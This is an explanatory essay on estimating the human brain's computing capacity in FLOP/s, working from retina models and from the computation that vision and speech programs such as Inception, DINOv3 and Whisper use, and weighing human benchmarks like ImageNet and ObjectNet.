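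Batty and colleagues published a different network in 2017. It predicts spikes from primate cells, which are a better guide to the human eye than a salamander's. The network is recurrent, with two layers of 50 units, and receives patches of 31 by 31 pixels. Carlsmith calculates that it uses about 100,000 FLOP per step. Each step lasts 0.83 milliseconds, so the network uses about 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s. A million ganglion cells would require about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s if each needed its own network, as Carlsmith assumes. Batty and colleagues shared much of their network between cells, so the true figure for this design may be much lower.

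Both networks are fairly accurate. A retina's response to the same film varies between showings, which limits how accurately any model can predict it. Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina*, estimated that a model could reach a correlation of at most about 0.80 with the salamander recordings, and found that the network of Maheswaranathan and colleagues reached 0.72. Squaring the ratio suggests that this network explains about 81 per cent of the variation that a model could explain. Carlsmith gives about 80 per cent for the network of Batty and colleagues.

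However, the recordings covered only a narrow range of conditions. When Baccus spoke to Open Philanthropy in 2020, his laboratory had hardly tested the salamander network in dim light or during rapid changes between bright and dim light. It also hadn't checked whether the network reproduced how different cells fire together, which may carry additional information.

### Useful function or exact signal

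For the same tissue, the networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times as many operations as Moravec's estimate:

| Estimate | What the program produces | Updates per second | Operations per cell per update | Operations per second for the retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Edges and movement | 10 | 100 | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | Firing rates of salamander cells | 100 | 90,000 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
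| Batty and colleagues | Spikes of primate cells | 1,200 | 100,000 | 10<sup>14</sup> |

The networks run more often, but most of the difference comes from the amount of computation in each run. Moravec's figure is for the computation needed to perform a useful function. A robot's program can find edges by any method and pass them on in any form that suits the robot, whereas the networks have to reproduce a biological signal, including details that may not affect what the animal sees.

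A machine that only has to see must perform the retina's function, but it doesn't need to reproduce the retina's exact signal. That signal matters for a retinal implant, because the patient's brain has to interpret it. Even for implants, Meister didn't think computation was the obstacle. Electrodes on the retina stimulate many fibres at once, and nobody knows beforehand which types of cell they will reach. As of 2019, people with implants couldn't read, and could tell letters apart only if each letter filled their whole field of view.

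A model can predict spikes well and still miss something important. Baccus gave the example of a tiger hiding in the bushes, which might account for only a tiny part of the correlation between the model's predictions and the retina's responses. Other errors may be harmless. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020) that researchers don't know which of a model's inaccuracies a person would notice.

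This uncertainty affects Moravec's figure too, since he didn't show that his edge and motion detections would give the rest of the visual system everything it needs. But the networks' figures look high compared with those for image classifiers. Carlsmith points out that EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognises objects in colour images of about 224 by 224 pixels, needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to process ten images per second. That is half as much as the salamander network needs for its small black-and-white patch. The classifier runs only a tenth as often, but it has to do something like edge detection before it can recognise anything.

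### Cheaper ways to imitate the retina

Carlsmith suspects that the networks are larger than they need to be, because their size depends on design choices that nobody has shown to be necessary. For instance, the first layer of the salamander network has a separate weight for every pixel in every frame. If each filter were instead a fixed spatial pattern combined with a fixed time course, the program could apply the pattern to each new frame with 225 multiplications, then combine the last 40 results with 40 more. That would take 265 multiplications per unit instead of 9,000, or about 34 times fewer. Real cells don't separate space and time so neatly, so this simplification might reduce accuracy.

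The retina's wiring also suggests a lower figure. Baccus thinks that a model of the whole retina would need roughly one simple unit per cell, with each unit taking a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a threshold. Carlsmith cites Sarpeshkar's estimate that the retina has about a billion synapses. One multiplication and one addition per synapse every 10 milliseconds would take 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, 50 times less than the lower of the two network estimates. Sarpeshkar's own estimate of the retina's computation is at least 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, based on one multiplication per synapse about 12 times per second.

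Newer models are more accurate or smaller than the old networks, but they don't clearly need less computation. The review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) concludes that two layers are often enough to predict responses to still pictures, while films of natural scenes seem to need at least three. This is compatible with Meister's model, which also has three stages if the inhibitory cells are included.

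Azeglio and colleagues changed the first layer so that it also multiplies pairs of nearby pixels, including pixels from different frames. Adding this to the network of Maheswaranathan and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.75. The new version matched the old one's best score with little more than half the training data. But the extra accuracy probably requires more computation, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the filter. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three frames has 27 values but 378 pairs, counting pairs of a value with itself.

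Dobek and colleagues instead built smaller networks, which treat a cell's activity as changing continuously over time and have one-fifth to one-eighth as many parameters as their copy of the older network. The better of their two designs came closer than the copy to the actual firing rates on average but was worse at timing the peaks. Its correlation was 0.48 to 0.57, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the copy. These scores are well below those in Azeglio and colleagues' paper, even for what should be the same network, so the two papers' results aren't directly comparable.

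The smaller number of parameters is weak evidence of less computation here. Dobek and colleagues' copy of the older network needs about 10,800 more parameters for each ganglion cell it predicts, because each cell has its own weights in the last layer. With 27 cells, that layer holds about 70 per cent of all the parameters. In Baccus's design, the last layer accounts for well under 1 per cent of the operations. The new networks save parameters mainly by replacing the last layer, and they still have to process the same 40 frames of video before that stage.

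### From the retina to the whole brain

Any estimate for the retina still needs a scaling factor. Carlsmith compares several, and the results differ enormously:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's 10<sup>9</sup> | From the networks' 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> |
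| Energy use | 4 × 10<sup>3</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>5</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Synapses | 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |

At the low end, a thousandth of an H100 chip could match the brain's capacity. At the high end, it would take 100,000 H100s.

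Even the ratio of sizes is uncertain, because the sources disagree about how big a retina is. Moravec describes it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Sarpeshkar gives 25 square centimetres and 0.16 millimetres, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times as large as the retina. Both areas look wrong, because an eyeball about 24 millimetres across has a surface of 18 square centimetres, and the retina lines well over half of the inside. If the retina covers 11 square centimetres at Sarpeshkar's thickness, the brain is about 8,500 times as large. Moravec's estimate for the brain would then fall from 10<sup>14</sup> to just under 10<sup>13</sup>.

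In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of brain emulation, argued that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and preferred to compare their neuron counts. The brain has 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> neurons and the retina has 10<sup>8</sup>, so the ratio is 1,000 to 10,000. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this must be a slip, since a ratio smaller than Moravec's would lower the estimate for the brain.

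Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, with the same materials and energy. He therefore expected it to maximize computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of neurons. He suggested that a single neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

Moravec seems to have the better argument on this point. His figures allow ten instructions per second for each neuron in the retina and 1,000 for each neuron in the brain. A typical brain neuron probably does more work than a typical retinal one, because most of the retina's neurons are photoreceptors and the retina has only about ten synapses per neuron, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in the brain.

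Sandberg's other objection is harder to answer. The retina is a thin, highly specialised sheet, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may be able to compute much more. Moravec conceded that the retina is untypical and said that the error could go either way. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into the average piece of brain, which would make 10<sup>14</sup> too high. But evolution may also have found better designs for the rest of the brain, because it doesn't have to be transparent, and the estimate would then be too low.

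Synapses do much of the computing, but scaling by their number ignores how active they are. A typical synapse in the brain probably receives no more than about one spike per second, while most cells in the retina signal continuously without spikes. Energy use at least partly reflects this activity, and the brain uses only about as much energy as 4,000 retinas. Multiplying the 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s for the retina's synapses by 4,000 gives 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. This is well within the component-count range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, but it is hardly independent support for that range because it also starts from a count of synapses.

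Moravec offered an independent check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain's capacity at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, but nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain's capacity were 10<sup>16</sup>, the match would imply an efficiency of one three-thousandth, which is no less plausible because the brain didn't evolve to play chess.

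Carlsmith treats the results based on the two networks as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Retina researchers were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, but had reservations. Meister would use it to set an upper limit, partly because a computer doesn't have to average over noisy neurons. Baccus said only "maybe" when asked whether modelling a cortical neuron takes about as much computation as modelling a retinal one. Signals in the retina run almost entirely in one direction, but areas of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another, so precise timing may matter more there. The retina also learns very little. Researchers have looked for more sophisticated kinds of learning in the retina, such as storing images, and haven't found them.

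## Estimating the brain's capacity from machine vision and hearing

The retina detects edges and movement but doesn't recognise anything. People need the cortex to name objects or transcribe speech, so the amount of computation that programs use for these tasks offers another way to estimate the brain's capacity. This method avoids scaling up from a thin sheet of tissue in the eye, but it requires judging how much of the brain does the equivalent of the program's work, which is at least as uncertain as the scaling.

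### Comparing two fractions

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) asked whether a computer with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s) exceeds the brain's basic capacity. He chose this figure because a laboratory could afford such a machine. In 2017, Nvidia introduced one with 0.96 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for $150,000, and a single H100 chip now does about as much. If affordable computers already exceed the brain when software becomes able to do most of what people do, that software will work faster than people from the start.

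The argument begins with a task that some program does about as well as people do. Running the program at human speed takes a certain number of FLOP/s, and dividing that number by 10<sup>15</sup> gives the fraction of a 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s machine that the task uses. This is the most reliable step because anyone can count a program's operations.

The next step is to estimate the task share, the fraction of the brain's current activity that a neural system would need to do the program's job. Drexler calls this the "task-INA fraction", where INA stands for immediate neural activity, which excludes the formation of long-term memories. The comparison therefore counts only the computation each side uses while running. No part of the brain does exactly what the program does, so nobody can measure the task share, but Drexler thinks common sense can put limits on it. The visual cortex takes up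 about 20 per cent of the brain and uses a lot of its resources to extract features from images, much as a classifier does. For this early part of vision, he finds it difficult to defend a task share above 0.1 or below 0.001.

The ratio R then compares the machine with the brain:

R = task share ÷ fraction of the machine

If a task takes up 1 per cent of the brain's activity and 0.01 per cent of the machine's capacity, the brain could run 100 such tasks at once and the machine 10,000, so R is 100.

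Unlike estimates based on counting components, this approach doesn't depend on how many operations a spike equals. It is also less sensitive to some of the hardware's other limits. If slow memory slows the machine on every task, it reduces both the operations available for the task and the machine's total, so the task's fraction of the total stays roughly the same.

Finally, if R is well above 1 for several different tasks, Drexler infers that the machine probably has more computing capacity than the whole brain.

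Drexler's example for vision is Inception, a Google network design that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. He estimates that it uses 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to process ten images per second, and he supposes that equivalent work would take 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which makes up at least 10 per cent of the brain. For hearing he uses Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) reported in *Deep Speech 2* that in several cases it was competitive with human transcribers on standard datasets. Drexler supposes that equivalent work would take 10 per cent of the areas that process sound and the meaning of words, which probably make up more than 1 per cent of the brain. His third example is Google's translation system, working at one sentence per second.

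| Task | FLOP/s at human speed | Fraction of the machine | Assumed task share | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 100 |
| Transcribing speech | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 1,000 |
| Translating text | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-2</sup> | 100 |

R is the ratio of a petaFLOP/s machine's capacity to the brain's, so dividing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s by R gives the brain's implied capacity. This is 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s for vision, at the very bottom of the range estimated by counting the brain's components, and 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s for speech, which is below that range. Moravec's estimate from the retina corresponds to an R of about 10. Drexler concludes that a petaFLOP/s machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. Anyone who disagrees has to believe that a wide range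 of substantial tasks would each take an implausibly small part of the brain's activity.

He also thinks his figures are biased in the brain's favour. He treats a region's share of the brain's volume as its share of the brain's activity, but the visual cortex is presumably more active than average when someone is looking at a picture. Assigning a larger share of the brain's activity to the task would make R larger still.

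### What Inception really needed

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed most of the Inception networks in *Going deeper with convolutions* to use about 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image. That is 3 billion FLOP, or 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s at ten images per second, so R is 33 instead of 100. Drexler says he rounds his numbers heavily, and a factor of three makes little difference here.

Accuracy makes a bigger difference. The team's entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition combined seven networks. On a sample of 1,500 pictures, the entry's five guesses left out the right category 6.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for one careful human annotator. Running all seven networks takes at least 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, which reduces R to about 5.

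A year later, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) showed that one network was enough to reach an error of 5.6 per cent. It used 5 billion multiply-adds per image, or 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s at ten images per second, which gives an R of 10. By 2020, EfficientNet-B2, the classifier that Carlsmith compared with the retina networks, had an error of about 5 per cent and needed only 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, which puts R back at 100.

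R for roughly the same task rose from 5 to 100 in about six years, although the brain and the machine in the comparison stayed the same. R therefore depends on the quality of the program as well as the capacity of the brain. An estimate of how much computation would be enough should use the program that really does the job with the least computation. An early, wasteful program makes R too low.

### How much of the visual cortex does the same job?

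Carlsmith made a similar estimate with EfficientNet-B2 but used a range of assumptions instead of one. The first unknown is how much of the visual cortex's capacity is used for something like image classification. The second is how many times more computation than EfficientNet-B2 a program would need to classify images as well as people in every respect. Carlsmith also assumed that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons.

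| Estimate | Share of the visual cortex | Share of the whole brain | Extra computation needed | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

In the middle row, for example, a hundred times 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s is 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. The whole brain needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s if this covers a thousandth of its work, and 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s if it covers a ten-thousandth.

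The tenfold allowance is for sharper input, because the network receives about 150,000 numbers per picture while an eye has a million ganglion cells. A hundredfold allowance is roughly enough to run BiT-L, a larger network that handles unfamiliar photographs better. The last factor of ten is a guess that Carlsmith admits pulling "out of thin air".

The results cover almost the same range as the component count. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that the component count isn't far too low, because estimates well above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s require rather extreme assumptions. EfficientNet-B2 would have to use only a thousandth of the computation needed to do the work of 1 per cent of V1.

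There is some evidence that classifiers and the visual cortex do overlapping work. Networks that learn only to name objects develop detectors for edges at particular angles in their early layers, like those in V1, and detectors for curves in later layers, like those in V4. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues used the features of such a network to predict how neurons in monkeys' V1 would respond to photographs. Their predictions accounted for about 52 per cent of the variation that any model based on the picture could explain.

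But most of the activity in V1 seems to have other causes. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons and required that the picture account for at least 15 per cent of a neuron's variation. Only about half the neurons met that requirement, and in those the picture accounted for about 28 per cent on average. Multiplying a half by 28 per cent and by another half suggests that a classifier accounts for at least 7 per cent of the activity in V1. If V1 has 0.3 to 3 per cent of the brain's neurons, as Carlsmith assumes, that is 0.02 to 0.2 per cent of the brain, slightly more than in the middle row.

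But a model can predict neural activity without performing the same computation. Konrad Kording warned Carlsmith that a trivial fact about a computer can account for half the variation in its transistors' activity. For instance, knowing that the computer is switched off at night helps predict that activity without revealing anything about what the transistors compute.

Some of the remaining activity in V1 also carries information. In mice, it depends on how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a virtual maze. In people, V1 fills in the missing stages of an apparent movement. Kate Storrs, a vision researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, said that naming the main object in a picture is a tiny part of what the visual system can do, since it also has to represent a three-dimensional space that a person can move around in.

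Carlsmith's biggest doubt is whether the task share means anything at all. Estimating it may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A wheelbarrow moves loads in a different way, so there may be no part of the legs that it replaces, and even a cautious estimate such as "at least a millionth" may be meaningless. One can compare how many sacks of grain each moves in an hour, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the horse would be left over for other work.

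If this objection is right, the true figure could fall outside even Drexler's widest limits. The objection seems strongest for tasks such as translation, where nobody can identify which part of the brain's work the program does. It is weaker for the early stages of vision, where networks and the cortex both detect edges in small regions of the image. A range of 0.1 to 10 per cent of the brain is therefore more convincing for detecting edges and textures than for naming a breed of dog.

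The estimates also depend on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, a program that locates every object in a picture and draws a box around it, needs about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per image, some 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith notes that starting from object detection could raise the estimates by a few orders of magnitude. With nothing else changed, the middle row would become 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. But locating every object must take more of the visual cortex than naming one, and people probably can't do it ten times per second. If it uses a ten times larger share of the visual cortex and people manage three scenes per second, the estimates rise by a factor of 9 instead of 300.

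### Repeating the calculation with DINOv3

Drexler used networks from 2014 to 2016, and vision networks have since become much larger. The largest version of DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters and divides an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 patches. Performing one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each patch takes 13.8 trillion FLOP, and comparing the patches with one another adds about 0.7 trillion. The total matches the 14.5 trillion reported by Siméoni and colleagues.

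At ten images per second, this network needs 1.45 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, or 14.5 per cent of a petaFLOP/s machine. If the task share is still 10<sup>-3</sup>, R is 0.007. The brain's implied capacity would then be 1.45 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, about 145 times the machine's and slightly above the top of the component-count range. In Drexler's calculation, the machine had 100 times the brain's capacity.

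The same task share is hard to justify, though, because DINOv3 does more than Inception. Inception outputs a score for each category, while DINOv3 outputs a description of every patch. Other programs can use these descriptions to outline objects, estimate distances, match points between two views of a scene or follow an object through a video. With one simple layer added, the network estimated distances in indoor photographs with a typical error of about 31 centimetres.

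If the brain would need 1 per cent of its activity for all this, R is 0.07. At Drexler's upper limit of 10 per cent, R is 0.7. R would reach 1, meaning the machine matched the brain, only if the share were 14.5 per cent, which by Drexler's figures is nearly three quarters of the visual cortex.

Locating objects takes even more computation. For this task, Siméoni and colleagues normally ran the network on images of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, which contain 16,384 patches. Applying the parameters to that many patches takes 2.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, not counting the comparisons. Doing this ten times per second would require more than two of Drexler's machines.

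The computing needed for training has also grown. Drexler estimated that his image and speech recognisers took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train. A petaFLOP/s machine could do this in under three hours, and he pointed out that people need months or years to learn the same skills. Training DINOv3 used 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which would take the same machine almost five years.

### Smaller networks with a large teacher

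One objection is that a large network may use more computation than its task requires. Siméoni and colleagues used distillation, in which a small network, the student, learns to imitate a large one, the teacher. Both process the same pictures, and training adjusts the student until its descriptions resemble the teacher's, while the teacher's parameters stay fixed. Running the teacher takes far more computation than running a student, so the team ran it once for each batch of pictures and shared the results among several students.

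The table shows what the students retain, with all three scores out of 100. The ImageNet scores use corrected labels, ObjectNet contains less typical photographs of everyday objects, and ADE20k measures how well a program divides a scene into regions such as wall, floor and chair.

| Network | Parameters | FLOP per image | R at a task share of 0.1% | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
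| ViT-S | 21 million | 6.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.6 | 87.0 | 50.9 | 47.0 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 2.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.5 | 89.3 | 64.1 | 51.8 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 7.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.14 | 90.2 | 74.8 | 54.9 |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 1.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.05 | 90.3 | 78.6 | 54.8 |
| Teacher | 6.7 billion | 1.45 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.007 | 90.4 | 79.0 | 55.9 |

ViT-L uses a twentieth of the teacher's computation and scores only 0.2 points lower on ImageNet and 1 point lower on ADE20k. The smallest student uses 1/230 of the teacher's computation and still scores 87 on ImageNet. Judged by ImageNet alone, almost all of the teacher's computation looks unnecessary.

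The students fall further behind the teacher on the other tests. On ObjectNet, ViT-S scores 28 points lower. The typical error in estimating indoor distances is 31 centimetres for the teacher, 35 for ViT-L and 40 for ViT-S. A large network does help, but the teacher needs 20 times as much computation as ViT-L to score 4 points higher on ObjectNet.

Distillation also works with a different kind of network, a convolutional design called ConvNeXt that applies small filters across the image. The smallest ConvNeXt student the team trained needs about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, which gives an R of about 5, and it scored 42.7 on ADE20k. The same network scored only 24.8 after conventional training on labelled pictures. Both versions perform the same operations, so the better training added about 18 points without adding computation. Nobody knows how much further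 better training could improve results, so the computation a current network uses is not a reliable measure of what the task requires.

Evidence from outside Meta is consistent with this but covers a narrower task. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) describes small networks that identify birds of prey. A teacher based on ViT-L recognised 97.6 per cent of the pictures of an average species, and three students combined recognised 95.3 per cent. The students therefore missed nearly twice as many, 4.7 per cent against 2.4 per cent. Using DINOv3 as the teacher instead of its predecessor made no clear difference to the students.

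Methods other than distillation can also produce programs that need less computing. Siméoni and colleagues compared their system for locating objects, built on DINOv3, with one built on EVA-02, a network with 300 million parameters. The DINOv3 system scored 65.6 on a standard test and the EVA-02 system scored 65.4, although EVA-02 has less than a twentieth as many parameters as DINOv3. The DINOv3 system's lead grew to 2.7 points on drawings, paintings and other unusual pictures. The comparison slightly favors EVA-02, because its developers adjusted the whole network to the task while DINOv3 stayed fixed.

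People who use DINOv3 don't always need the teacher. *UltraBench 2* (2026), which compares vision models on ultrasound scans, uses four of the students, with 86 to 307 million parameters, as a strong general-purpose baseline.

ViT-L therefore seems a fairer basis for the calculation than either Inception or the 6.7-billion-parameter teacher. At ten images per second it needs 7.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. A task share of 0.1 to 1 per cent gives an R of 0.14 to 1.4 and implies that the brain's capacity is between 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Using images of 256 by 256 pixels would reduce the computation by a factor of four or five, and may be closer to what a person sees at a glance, since only the fovea sees sharply. On these assumptions, a petaFLOP/s machine has very roughly the capacity of a brain. Drexler's conclusion that such a machine at least equals the brain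 may still hold, but a margin of 100 looks too large.

### Speech and other sounds

A microphone delivers far fewer numbers than a camera, so hearing should need less computation than vision, and in these programs it does. The largest version of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, has about 1.5 billion parameters and divides sound into 50 slices per second. Applying every parameter to every slice would take 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. The actual figure is closer to 10<sup>11</sup>, because the program uses many of the parameters mainly when it writes the next piece of a word. This is about one-seventieth of what ViT-L needs for ten images per second.

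It is also 100 times Drexler's figure for Deep Speech 2. At his task share of 10<sup>-3</sup>, R falls from 1,000 to 10. Whisper's smallest version has 39 million parameters and needs at most 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s, which gives an R of at least 250, but it makes considerably more mistakes. As with vision, the result depends on the accuracy required.

The comparison also depends on how quickly the program must respond. Whisper processes recordings in blocks of 30 seconds, while a person understands a sentence as it arrives. A program that kept up with live speech by reprocessing the last 30 seconds every second would need up to 30 times as much computation, and R would drop below 1. The extra computation comes from using a program unsuited to the task, because recognisers designed for live speech avoid most of this repetition.

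The task share is even less certain for speech than for vision. Recognising words in a noisy room requires knowledge of what people are likely to say, and this knowledge isn't confined to the brain areas that process sound. If transcription takes 1 per cent of the brain's activity instead of 0.1 per cent, R for Whisper's largest version is 100.

An older estimate from hearing, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts with the simpler task of working out where a sound comes from. It uses Lloyd Watts's simulation of the part of the auditory system that does this. According to Carlsmith, who didn't check the figures, the simulation needs 10<sup>11</sup> calculations per second for about 0.1 per cent of the brain, which scales up to 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain.

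A much simpler program can locate a single sound in a quiet room without echoes. Sound reaches the far ear up to about 0.7 milliseconds after the near ear, or 11 samples at 16,000 samples per second. The program can shift one ear's signal by each of the 23 possible delays and find the one that best matches the other ear's signal. This takes fewer than a million operations per second, about 100,000 times less than Watts's simulation. If the program did everything the 0.1 per cent of the brain does, the whole brain would need only 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s, less than a phone provides. That estimate is absurdly low because people can also locate sounds among echoes and other noises. A program's computing needs are good evidence about the brain's only if the program can do the job under the conditions that people face.

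### From a few tasks to the whole brain

Even a perfect estimate for vision or speech would cover only part of what the brain does. Drexler's last step assumes that the rest of the brain's work would need about as little computing, and his choice of tasks may make that amount look smaller than it is. Programs could already do all three tasks well on the hardware of the 2010s. He could not have included a task that needed 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, because hardly anyone could have run the program. None of the tasks involves controlling a body.

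Another bias comes from tasks for which the brain is poorly suited. Carlsmith gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which takes a great many spikes in the brain but only one FLOP on a computer. If the multiplication occupies 1 per cent of the brain's activity for a minute, R is about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, which is far too high to be a plausible ratio of the machine's capacity to the brain's. The same bias could affect translation to a lesser degree, since people have been translating for only a tiny part of their evolutionary history.

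This is why Carlsmith considers recognising objects, which the brain evolved to do, a better test than arithmetic or board games. Vision also gives some of the lowest values of R among the tasks discussed here.

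## What counts as human-level vision

Drexler's and Carlsmith's estimates both start with a program that recognises objects about as well as people do. Whether a program does so depends on which people it is compared with, how long they looked at the pictures and what the pictures showed. A program can need a hundred times as much computation to pass a stricter test, and programs still do worse than people on some tests.

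### The human score on ImageNet

In February 2015, the Microsoft paper *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network whose five guesses left out the right category for 4.94 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures. Its subtitle described this as surpassing human-level performance, because the accepted human error was 5.1 per cent.

That figure comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and is based on one person. The annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 on a web page that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures of each. A second annotator practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0 per cent wrong. In almost half of those errors, the second annotator had not noticed the right category on the list. The two needed about a minute per picture on average, and several minutes for some breeds of dog, bird or monkey.

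A sample of 1,500 pictures has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, so 4.94 per cent was a tie with one well-practised person. Networks soon clearly beat that person's score. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 3.57 per cent in 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) lists an error rate of 1.47 per cent for a 2025 network that needs about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per picture, more than 100 times as much as one of the 2014 Inception networks.

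Scores this good partly reflect how well a network predicts the habits of the people who labelled ImageNet. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation pictures and found about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong. A third of the pictures show more than one of the categories, and 3.8 per cent show none. With the new labels, networks trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2 points on their first guess, but multimodal models gained 5 or 6. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 76.4 to 82.4 per cent in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). The trained networks probably gained less because they had learned some of the labelling mistakes along with the categories.

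The task also leaves out most of seeing. A program can get full marks without locating the object, counting how many there are or identifying what else is in the scene. Programs have improved at some of this too. According to *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), multimodal models now describe scenes much as people do, while older programs' descriptions were worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones on the harder of two sets of pictures.

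The minute spent on each picture matters for any comparison with the brain. At the component-count range for the visual areas, 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, a minute of vision takes about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The labeller spent much of that minute scrolling through a list, but nobody has shown that a person can reach 5.1 per cent error in the tenth of a second usually assumed in such comparisons.

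### Unfamiliar viewpoints and backgrounds

Photographs online mostly show chairs upright and teapots in kitchens, so a network can do well by learning the positions and settings in which objects usually appear. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to remove these clues. They paid 5,982 people to photograph objects at home, randomly assigning the room, the camera angle and one of 50 rotations. They checked all 95,824 pictures and kept 50,000. These cover 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

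Networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet's pictures of the same categories. ResNet-152's first guess was right only 29 per cent of the time. Seven people got about 95 per cent in a preliminary test, but their task was slightly different, as they had to say which objects were in the scene. The networks' lower scores were partly due to clutter. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) found that cropping the pictures to the object raised scores by around 30 per cent at best, which still left a gap of at least 15 per cent to ImageNet.

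*Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a family of networks from Meta that recovered most of the lost accuracy. They learned from 5.4 billion captioned pictures. They name an object by finding the category name that best matches the picture, without training on the test's own categories. The table gives their scores on ObjectNet and on two tests discussed below. The FLOP figures are calculated from the sizes of the networks and the pictures.

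| Version | Parameters | FLOP per picture | ObjectNet, 113 kinds | ObjectNet, 313 kinds | ImageNet-A | 2,101 species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90 million | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 71.9% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 25.9% |
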